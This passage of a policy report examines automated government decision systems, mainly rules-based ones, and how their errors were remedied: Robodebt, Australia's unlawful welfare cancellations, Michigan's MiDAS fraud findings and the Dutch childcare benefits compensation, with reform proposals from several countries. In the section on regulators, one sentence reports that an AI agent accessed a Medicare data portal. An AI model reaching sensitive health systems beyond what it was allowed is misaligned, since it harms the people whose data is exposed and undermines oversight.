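Newer Australian research found a similar gap. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a check of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy on how it did. Ky Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* later reported that at least 23 agencies used automated decisions, but the research showed only that 23 were authorised to, and an outsider could not tell from most of their websites whether they did.

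A direct search finds more automated systems than voluntary disclosure does. An audit in New South Wales found 275 automated tools, according to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*. Auditors could repeat this kind of search every year or two and compare the results with the register. An authority that had left out a system would then have to explain why.

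An impact assessment asks an authority to examine a system's risks before using it. The usual weakness is that the authority assesses itself. Publishing the assessment helps because outsiders can dispute the answers, but its usefulness still depends on the questions it covers. Robodebt would have passed an assessment that covered data security and bias but not compliance with the statute. Listing the scheme in a register would not have been enough to stop it either, since it continued long after critics had explained the averaging error.

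### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission made two recommendations on automation in its final report of July 2023. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with a clear route to review, plain-language information on departmental websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts (Recommendation 17.1). It also recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for their technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability (Recommendation 17.2).

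The word "consider" weakened both recommendations, because a government could accept them without promising a law or an auditor. Recommendation 17.2 also left lawfulness off its list of things to audit, so an auditor who followed the list could have missed Robodebt's central fault.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), lists 41 submissions, eight roundtables, three smaller discussions and 20 survey responses. Eighteen of the 20 survey respondents thought it very important to be able to ask for a review, and 17 thought it very important that a person be able to fix an error. Half wanted stricter rules for automated systems than for officials, and none wanted looser ones. Twenty volunteers are not a representative sample of the country, but the submissions and meetings also favoured explanations,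 human intervention and audits, with few exemptions.

One option in the consultation paper would let a system make only favourable decisions and send the rest to an official. The department doubted that this would help where the law leaves no discretion, since the official would have to reach the same result more slowly. That is true if the facts are right, but if the database has the wrong date of birth, an official who looks at the file may prevent a wrongful refusal.

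More than a year after the consultation closed, there was still no bill. The Australian Government (2026), in a response to a Senate inquiry tabled on 1 April 2026, said it had accepted both recommendations and was still developing the framework, which would apply to simple software as well as AI. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they substantially automate and what kinds of personal information they use. People will have to find and read the policy, which will not explain their own case. The government is still considering a right to ask for such an explanation.

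In July 2026 the government included the framework among five AI safety priorities. The commitment, published by the Attorney-General's Department, puts the Attorney-General in charge of better regulating automated decisions in federal agencies. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department began work on 15 July to co-ordinate policy, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. Henry Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that the supposedly new commitment on automated decisions dated from the Royal Commission's report, and asked how the priorities fitted together and who would drive them.

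Meanwhile, agencies kept automating. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October that some of the most severe automated welfare penalties would resume the following week, more than two years after the first suspensions. The employment department said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions. A general framework might have specified in advance what the department had to prove and to whom.

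### The private member's bill of September 2026

Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September, with Monique Ryan, another independent, as seconder. It would set one standard for federal agencies but would not give them any new power to automate, which would still have to come from other laws. According to a machine-written summary published by OPAX, its main provisions are:

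- a ban on unlawful automation, and on automating discretionary judgements except in specified cases;
- a risk assessment before an agency automates;
- notice and a meaningful explanation for the people affected;
- the ability for a person to override high-risk systems, while existing rights of review continue;
- a public register, with review and audit functions for the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

The bill would let the ombudsman examine a system without waiting for complaints. Because it is not limited to AI, it would also cover software like Robodebt's. The government's AI policy of December 2025 is mandatory for agencies, but Chaney's policy paper had criticised it for leaving out rules-based tools, which make up most of the automation in question.

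How much the bill would change depends on details such as which systems count as high-risk and which discretionary decisions the ban would not cover. A right to review achieves little if the reviewer must use the same tool. Kate Chaney MP's paper says that an outside reviewer of a high-risk decision should be able to remake it manually. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement issued with the bill, she promised a "fast, genuine right to review" and complained that the government's remedy for aged care would cover only cases that were "clearly incorrect".

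Chaney reports that more than 80% of the 761 people who answered her survey were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules. The respondents were constituents who chose to reply to Chaney, their MP, so the figures are weak evidence of national opinion. Organisations for older and disabled people also want safeguards. In Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the head of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations asked for human oversight and a meaningful right to human review.

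The bill is unlikely to pass. The House of Representatives, where the governing Labor Party has a majority, had not voted on it by late November 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards. A spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said consultations were continuing so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable". This reason has some merit, since a law covering every agency needs more care than a fix to one tool. But the public consultation had ended 20 months earlier, and the government still passed a law in 2026 that widened automation in disability insurance.

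### Canada, the United States and the Council of Europe

Canada has had general rules since 2019 under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments. The directive covers any technology that helps an official make an administrative decision or makes it in the official's place, including systems that apply fixed rules. A department must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, consult its lawyers from the start, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

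The assessment is a questionnaire that gives the system a percentage score and places it in one of four levels. At the two higher levels, above 50%, a person must make the final decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for its precautions, the score falls by 15%. A system that scores 54% would be in level III, but with good precautions its score drops to about 46%, which puts it in level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. Consultation and documentation can therefore remove the safeguard that matters most to someone with an unusual case, although rewarding precautions is reasonable in general.

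The directive is also a government policy rather than a statute, so ministers can change it without Parliament, and its enforcement is mainly internal. In November 2025, Canada opened a register that listed more than 400 AI systems in 42 institutions. Departments had by then published only a few dozen impact assessments. Many of the listed systems do not make decisions about people and need no assessment, but an obvious first step for auditors is to check whether the others have been assessed.

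The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It replaced M-24-10, which Abiri cites as a sign that regulators had begun to write notice, human consideration and remedies into their rules. The newer memo keeps much of this for "high-impact" AI, systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer people human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

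The duty to stop is stronger than anything in Australia's current rules. However, the memo excludes software that only follows human-written rules, and it gives individuals no right to sue. Its predecessor lasted about a year, so a new administration could replace this one just as quickly.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty and therefore harder to discard. Each party must ensure that people receive enough information to contest decisions made or substantially informed by an AI system, and that they can complain to a competent authority. Each party must also have independent oversight bodies with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members, and binds only the states that ratify it. Those states report to a conference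 of the parties, and the treaty has no court of its own to enforce it.

Of these instruments, only Canada's clearly covers a program like Robodebt's. The American memo and the European treaty depend on definitions of AI that would probably exclude it. Canada's requirement to consult lawyers would not have been enough, since Australian officials consulted lawyers and ignored their advice. Publishing an assessment that described the averaging would have made that advice much harder to ignore.

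### One regulator or stronger existing bodies

Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates them, which leaves some people without redress. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce the rules. In November the Australian government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

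A central regulator could employ specialists whom a small ombudsman's office could not afford. It would also give people one place to complain, so the student would not have to know whether her problem concerns data protection, discrimination or benefits law. If one company sold the same faulty scoring tool to 30 councils, the regulator could order a single repair instead of waiting for 30 investigations.

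But an AI regulator would probably have power only over systems that meet the definition of AI, which could exclude Robodebt, the Australian benefit cancellations and the aged care tool. Machine learning experts would also have no special advantage in noticing that a rule contradicts a statute. A regulator created in response to a security breach may have more urgent work than reviewing a housing allowance.

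Ombudsmen can already review administrative decisions, whatever technology produces them. They receive the complaints and know the agencies, but most lack technical staff and a way to deal with an agency that refuses to act. Parliament could pay for the staff and require agencies to respond publicly to each recommendation within, for example, 60 days. It could also let the ombudsman take disputed legal questions to court. With that power, Australia's ombudsman could have asked a judge in 2017 which of the two contradictory pieces of advice on averaging was right.

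For benefits, permits and public services, the better first step is therefore to strengthen the existing bodies and give the ombudsman, auditors and data protection authority a shared team of technical experts. A central regulator makes more sense for the companies that supply AI systems, which an ombudsman usually cannot investigate. The Netherlands has combined the two approaches since 2023, when its data protection authority began to co-ordinate the supervision of algorithms while other regulators kept their own powers. Such arrangements still need funding. An ombudsman with five staff and a duty to audit every federal system could audit only a few each year, and would probably learn about problems in the others from complaints.

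## Correcting thousands of wrong decisions

Once a court, an ombudsman or the agency itself establishes that an automated rule was wrong, somebody has to correct the decisions based on it. This work, called remediation, usually falls to the agency that made the mistake, which may have poor records and too few staff even for its ordinary work.

### The steps of remediation

In the earlier example, a program wrongly counted student loans as income and cost 20,000 people £600 each. To stop adding to the harm, the agency must first switch off the rule, call off its debt collectors and hold back letters that are about to go out. Australia's employment department (DEWR) stopped cancelling payments in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that, seven months later, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that they could lose their payment if they missed another task.

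The agency then has to find everyone affected. This is easy if the fault left a trace in the records, such as a loan entered in the income field. Otherwise, the agency must choose between a broad search, which includes some people who lost nothing, and a narrow one, which misses people who may never come forward. Starting with a broad search is safer because the agency can remove names later.

Software can often reverse the wrong decisions. It could recalculate all 20,000 allowances overnight, leaving out the loans, and pay the difference. Officials need to open the files only if the right answer depends on a judgement or on evidence the agency lacks.

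Repaying the £600 does not make up for an overdraft or an eviction, so the agency also has to decide on compensation. It can assess each person's loss or pay everyone a flat sum. Let *L* be the flat sum, *s* the share of people on the list who deserve it, and *a* the cost of assessing one case. Paying all *N* people costs *NL*. Assessing everyone and paying only those who deserve it costs *N*(*a* + *sL*). Paying everyone is therefore cheaper when *a* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L*.

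If the flat sum is £200 and 90% of the people deserve it, the unnecessary payments average £20 a person, and hardly any assessment costs less than that. If the sum is £30,000 and 60% deserve it, the unnecessary payments average £12,000 a person, and assessment is well worth its cost. The formula leaves out the delay that assessment causes, which is another reason to pay a flat sum. It also leaves out people whose losses far exceed the flat sum, who need an individual assessment whatever it costs.

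Finally, the agency has to tell people about the correction. The most reliable way is to pay the money into the account it already uses for their benefits and send a letter explaining the amount and how to claim more. If a scheme requires people to apply, some of them will not get the money.

### Robodebt: automatic refunds and two settlements

The Australian government knew who it had taken money from, so it could refund Robodebt payments without waiting for applications. By the end of July 2020, eight months after it stopped relying on averaged income, it had repaid A$224 million to more than 145,000 people. About 381,000 people eventually received refunds.

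Refunds did not compensate people for the harm the debts had caused. Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. People who had lost money to these debts received a share without having to register, on average less than A$300 each.

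The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful and likely to do harm, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both. The government settled in 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it.

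The court did so on 23 June 2026. The judge, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, thought that the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's problems were plain. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million:

- A$475 million in compensation;
- up to A$60 million for administration;
- A$13.5 million for legal costs.

The company that financed the appeal had asked for A$71.25 million of the compensation. The judge allowed it A$35 million.

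Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. A person who paid more than they owed can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. Someone who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. An individual assessment can provide up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, plus compensation for other losses. People made ill by the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should begin in mid-2028.

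This time people had to register. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 would get nothing, though the court later included people who registered by 15 May. Only about 34% of the class registered, or some 125,000 people according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). One objector pointed out that many members of the class were vulnerable and had received the first settlement without doing anything. Beach acknowledged that some people struggle with any official procedure, but considered registration reasonable in such a complex settlement.

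That is convincing for the individual assessments, but much less so for the A$1,750 payments, since the government can tell from its own data who qualifies. The real obstacle was the size of the fund, because paying A$1,750 to all 381,000 people who had lost money would have cost about A$667 million. Requiring registration made larger payments possible for those who registered, at the expense of those who did not.

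### The unlawful cancellations: assessing 964 people one by one

DEWR had a much easier task. It knew the names of the 964 job seekers whose payments it had unlawfully cancelled, and each had lost about four weeks of payments. It could have compensated them all, but it offered compensation only where it decided that an official using the discretion properly would not have cancelled the payment. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended A$936,125 for 651 people, an average of about A$1,440 each.

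The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that month that this approach was neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR had first written to people on 5 June 2025, eleven months after stopping the cancellations, and its letter left out the date of the cancellation and the reasons for it. Yet people who disagreed with a refusal had to supply information about events up to three years old, and those who had borrowed money to get by had to claim the cost separately. The letter telling people they would receive compensation did not include the amount.

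DEWR's reasoning has some merit, since a person whose payment an official would lawfully have stopped is no worse off in the end. The ombudsman replied that these people had still lost the money they lived on through an unlawful decision. DEWR also saved little by not paying the other 313 people, which would have cost about A$450,000 at the same average. If each of the 964 files took an official one day, the review took more than four years of one person's work, or over A$500,000 at an assumed A$120,000 a year.

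The ombudsman recommended that DEWR consider all of a person's losses, including stress, and help people describe them before it decides. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025). By then it had decided most of the cases, so the change will help the people in those cases only if DEWR reopens their files. Some of the paused penalties were due to resume in late October 2026.

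A much larger correction may follow. The ombudsman also mentioned concerns about cancellations under the separate rule for job seekers who do not get back in touch, and cited an analysis in *The Guardian* that put the number of people affected at more than 300,000. If a reviewer handled one file a day, reviewing that many would take about 1,360 years of work.

### Michigan: seven years to establish a right to damages

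From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS could find people guilty of unemployment benefit fraud in Michigan without any official taking part. It compared their claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt spread income evenly over fortnights. It sent its questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer opened. A person who did not answer could have to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

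The unemployment agency later reviewed its 62,784 fraud findings from this period. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Officials had taken part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. By August 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million.

Some of the accused had gone bankrupt, and the refunds did not compensate them for that. A class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in September 2015. The agency argued that the claimants had sued too late, and that nobody could claim damages from the state for violating its own constitution. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court largely rejected the first argument, counting the time limit from the day the state took the money. In July 2022 it rejected the second by four votes to three. It held that people could claim damages for a violation of due process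 unless the constitution left the remedy to another branch of government or the legislature had provided an adequate one.

Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in early 2024. Most of the delay was over whether any compensation was available, a question that a statute could have settled in advance.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch government, by contrast, promised compensation early and generously. In December 2020 it decided that every parent whom the tax authority had wronged in the childcare benefits scandal would receive at least €30,000. Under this Catshuis scheme, named after the prime minister's official residence, a quick first check decides who gets the €30,000, and a full assessment then establishes whether more is due (Ergin and Palmen, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). Sandra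 Palmen, whose 2017 legal memo the benefits division had ignored, has since become the junior finance minister in charge of the compensation operation.

More than 69,000 parents applied before registration closed at the end of 2023. By the end of 2025 the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 of them, about 63%, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). They received €40,400 on average, though about 60% got only the minimum. The state also wrote off €1.06 billion in public debts, paid off private debts for 15,502 parents and gave 115,368 children about €7,000 each. The operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in all.

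The first check was quick but wrongly rejected 14,805 parents, a third of all those who qualified. They were recognised only after the full assessment.

In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024), the ministry promised to finish the full assessments by the end of 2025, and it did, except for a few parents it could not reach and some late applicants. But by then courts had ordered the recovery organisation 17,937 times to decide individual parents' cases by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, nearly four in five. Another 8,703 objections were still pending. The committee that advises on objections took 21 weeks on average, although the law allows 12 weeks for the whole decision, plus one six-week extension.

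### Why a remedy for inaction produced more of it

This is partly because each parent needed multiple decisions. The first check and the full assessment alone required almost 140,000, not counting objections or claims for further damage, and each stage had its own deadline.

The flat payment did not reduce this work much, because accepting it did not close the case. Only 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and gave up the full assessment. The others could keep the money whatever the assessment found, so they had good reason to continue.

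The work also depended on old files, some more than a thousand pages long. Staff had to black out other people's details before releasing the files, which took 91 days on average in 2025. Parents who claimed further damage went to a committee that examined each loss separately. At the committee's pace, the remaining claims would have taken another ten to twenty years, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).

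Court orders and daily penalties could not fix the delays. They work only if making delay more expensive can get an authority to decide sooner. The recovery organisation had grown from 420 full-time posts in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later, so the state was willing to spend money, but the procedure was too slow for the number of claims. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. The Ministry of Finance conceded that the system for further damage could not handle so many parents in time and therefore had not complied with the law.

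The ministry now also uses fixed amounts for further damage. Parents can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, whose settlements have averaged more than €76,000, or use an online service, MijnHerstel. Parents who were still waiting for the old committee and had not chosen either route were due to move to MijnHerstel on 1 September 2026. A parent whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but must show that the benefit debt probably caused the losses.

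The government still aims to pay everyone by the end of 2027. It expects about 26,000 claims for further damage and had settled some 3,300 by March 2026. To meet the target, it would have to settle well over 1,000 a month from July. SGH is aiming for about 390 a month in 2026, and MijnHerstel produced around 75 signed settlements in its first six months. The target looks unachievable unless MijnHerstel settles claims far faster.

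### The four cases compared

| Case | People affected | First warning to stop | Stop to payment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | 5 years | Under 1 year (refunds); 2 to 3 years (first settlement); about 7 years (second) | A$1.4 billion |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 43,753 recognised parents | 7 years | Under 1 year (first 280 parents); up to 6 years or more (others) | €6.9 billion by end of 2025 |
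| Australian cancellations | 964 | 10 months | About 1 year | A$0.9 million by December 2025 |
| Michigan | About 44,000 false findings | 4 months | 2 years (refunds); over 8 years (damages) | US$41 million |

The starting dates involve some judgement. Robodebt is dated from the legal advice of late 2014, before the scheme existed, and Michigan from the first federal lawsuit in April 2015, although claimants had complained earlier. The costs are not strictly comparable. More than half of the Robodebt figure is refunds of money people had paid, while the Dutch figure includes running costs and help for children. The New Daily puts the cost of Robodebt above A$2.4 billion, which seems to include debts that the government cancelled without collecting.

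Refunding money using the agency's own records took far less time than compensating people for harm. In Michigan, refunds took two years because the agency reviewed the findings first, while damages took more than eight.

### Generosity, accuracy and public expense

In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC* reported that at least 20,000 Dutch parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit for not answering letters. If the tax authority could not show that it had sent the letters, this could count in the parent's favour. *NRC* relied on mailing records that the assessors had not used. At €30,000 each, 20,000 mistaken payments would total €600 million.

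Palmen rejected the report. She argued that the records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied, and that many parents qualified on several grounds. She also refused to reassess anyone, because the state had promised that parents could keep the money. She is right to keep that promise, and the records are indeed not enough to decide an individual case. But the ministry could reassess a few hundred randomly selected volunteers and guarantee that none would have to repay anything. Volunteers might not be typical, but the public would have a better estimate than it has now.

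Strict checking is expensive too. The government has budgeted roughly €1.1 billion for running costs from 2026 onward, though these mostly concern later stages. Paying €30,000 to the parents it rejected as well would have cost about another €770 million, but promising that sum to every applicant would have attracted many more applicants.

The size of the flat sum was more of a problem than the use of one. A parent who had wrongly lost €500 received the same minimum as one who had lost €25,000. A sum that rises with the wrongful debt would cost less and give people with weak claims less reason to apply. The agency could calculate it from its own records and pay it automatically. If it refunded the debt plus 50%, a mother who had wrongly repaid €12,000 would receive €18,000, and a family that had repaid €500 would receive €750.

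Some families suffered badly over a small debt, so such a scheme would still need to offer individual assessments. Australia makes claimants choose between a flat sum and an assessment, which keeps the number of assessments down but puts pressure on someone who needs money now to accept A$1,750 for a claim worth A$30,000. The agency could instead pay the flat sum at once and deduct it from any later award. People with large losses could then afford to wait for an assessment, and those with small losses would have little reason to ask for one.
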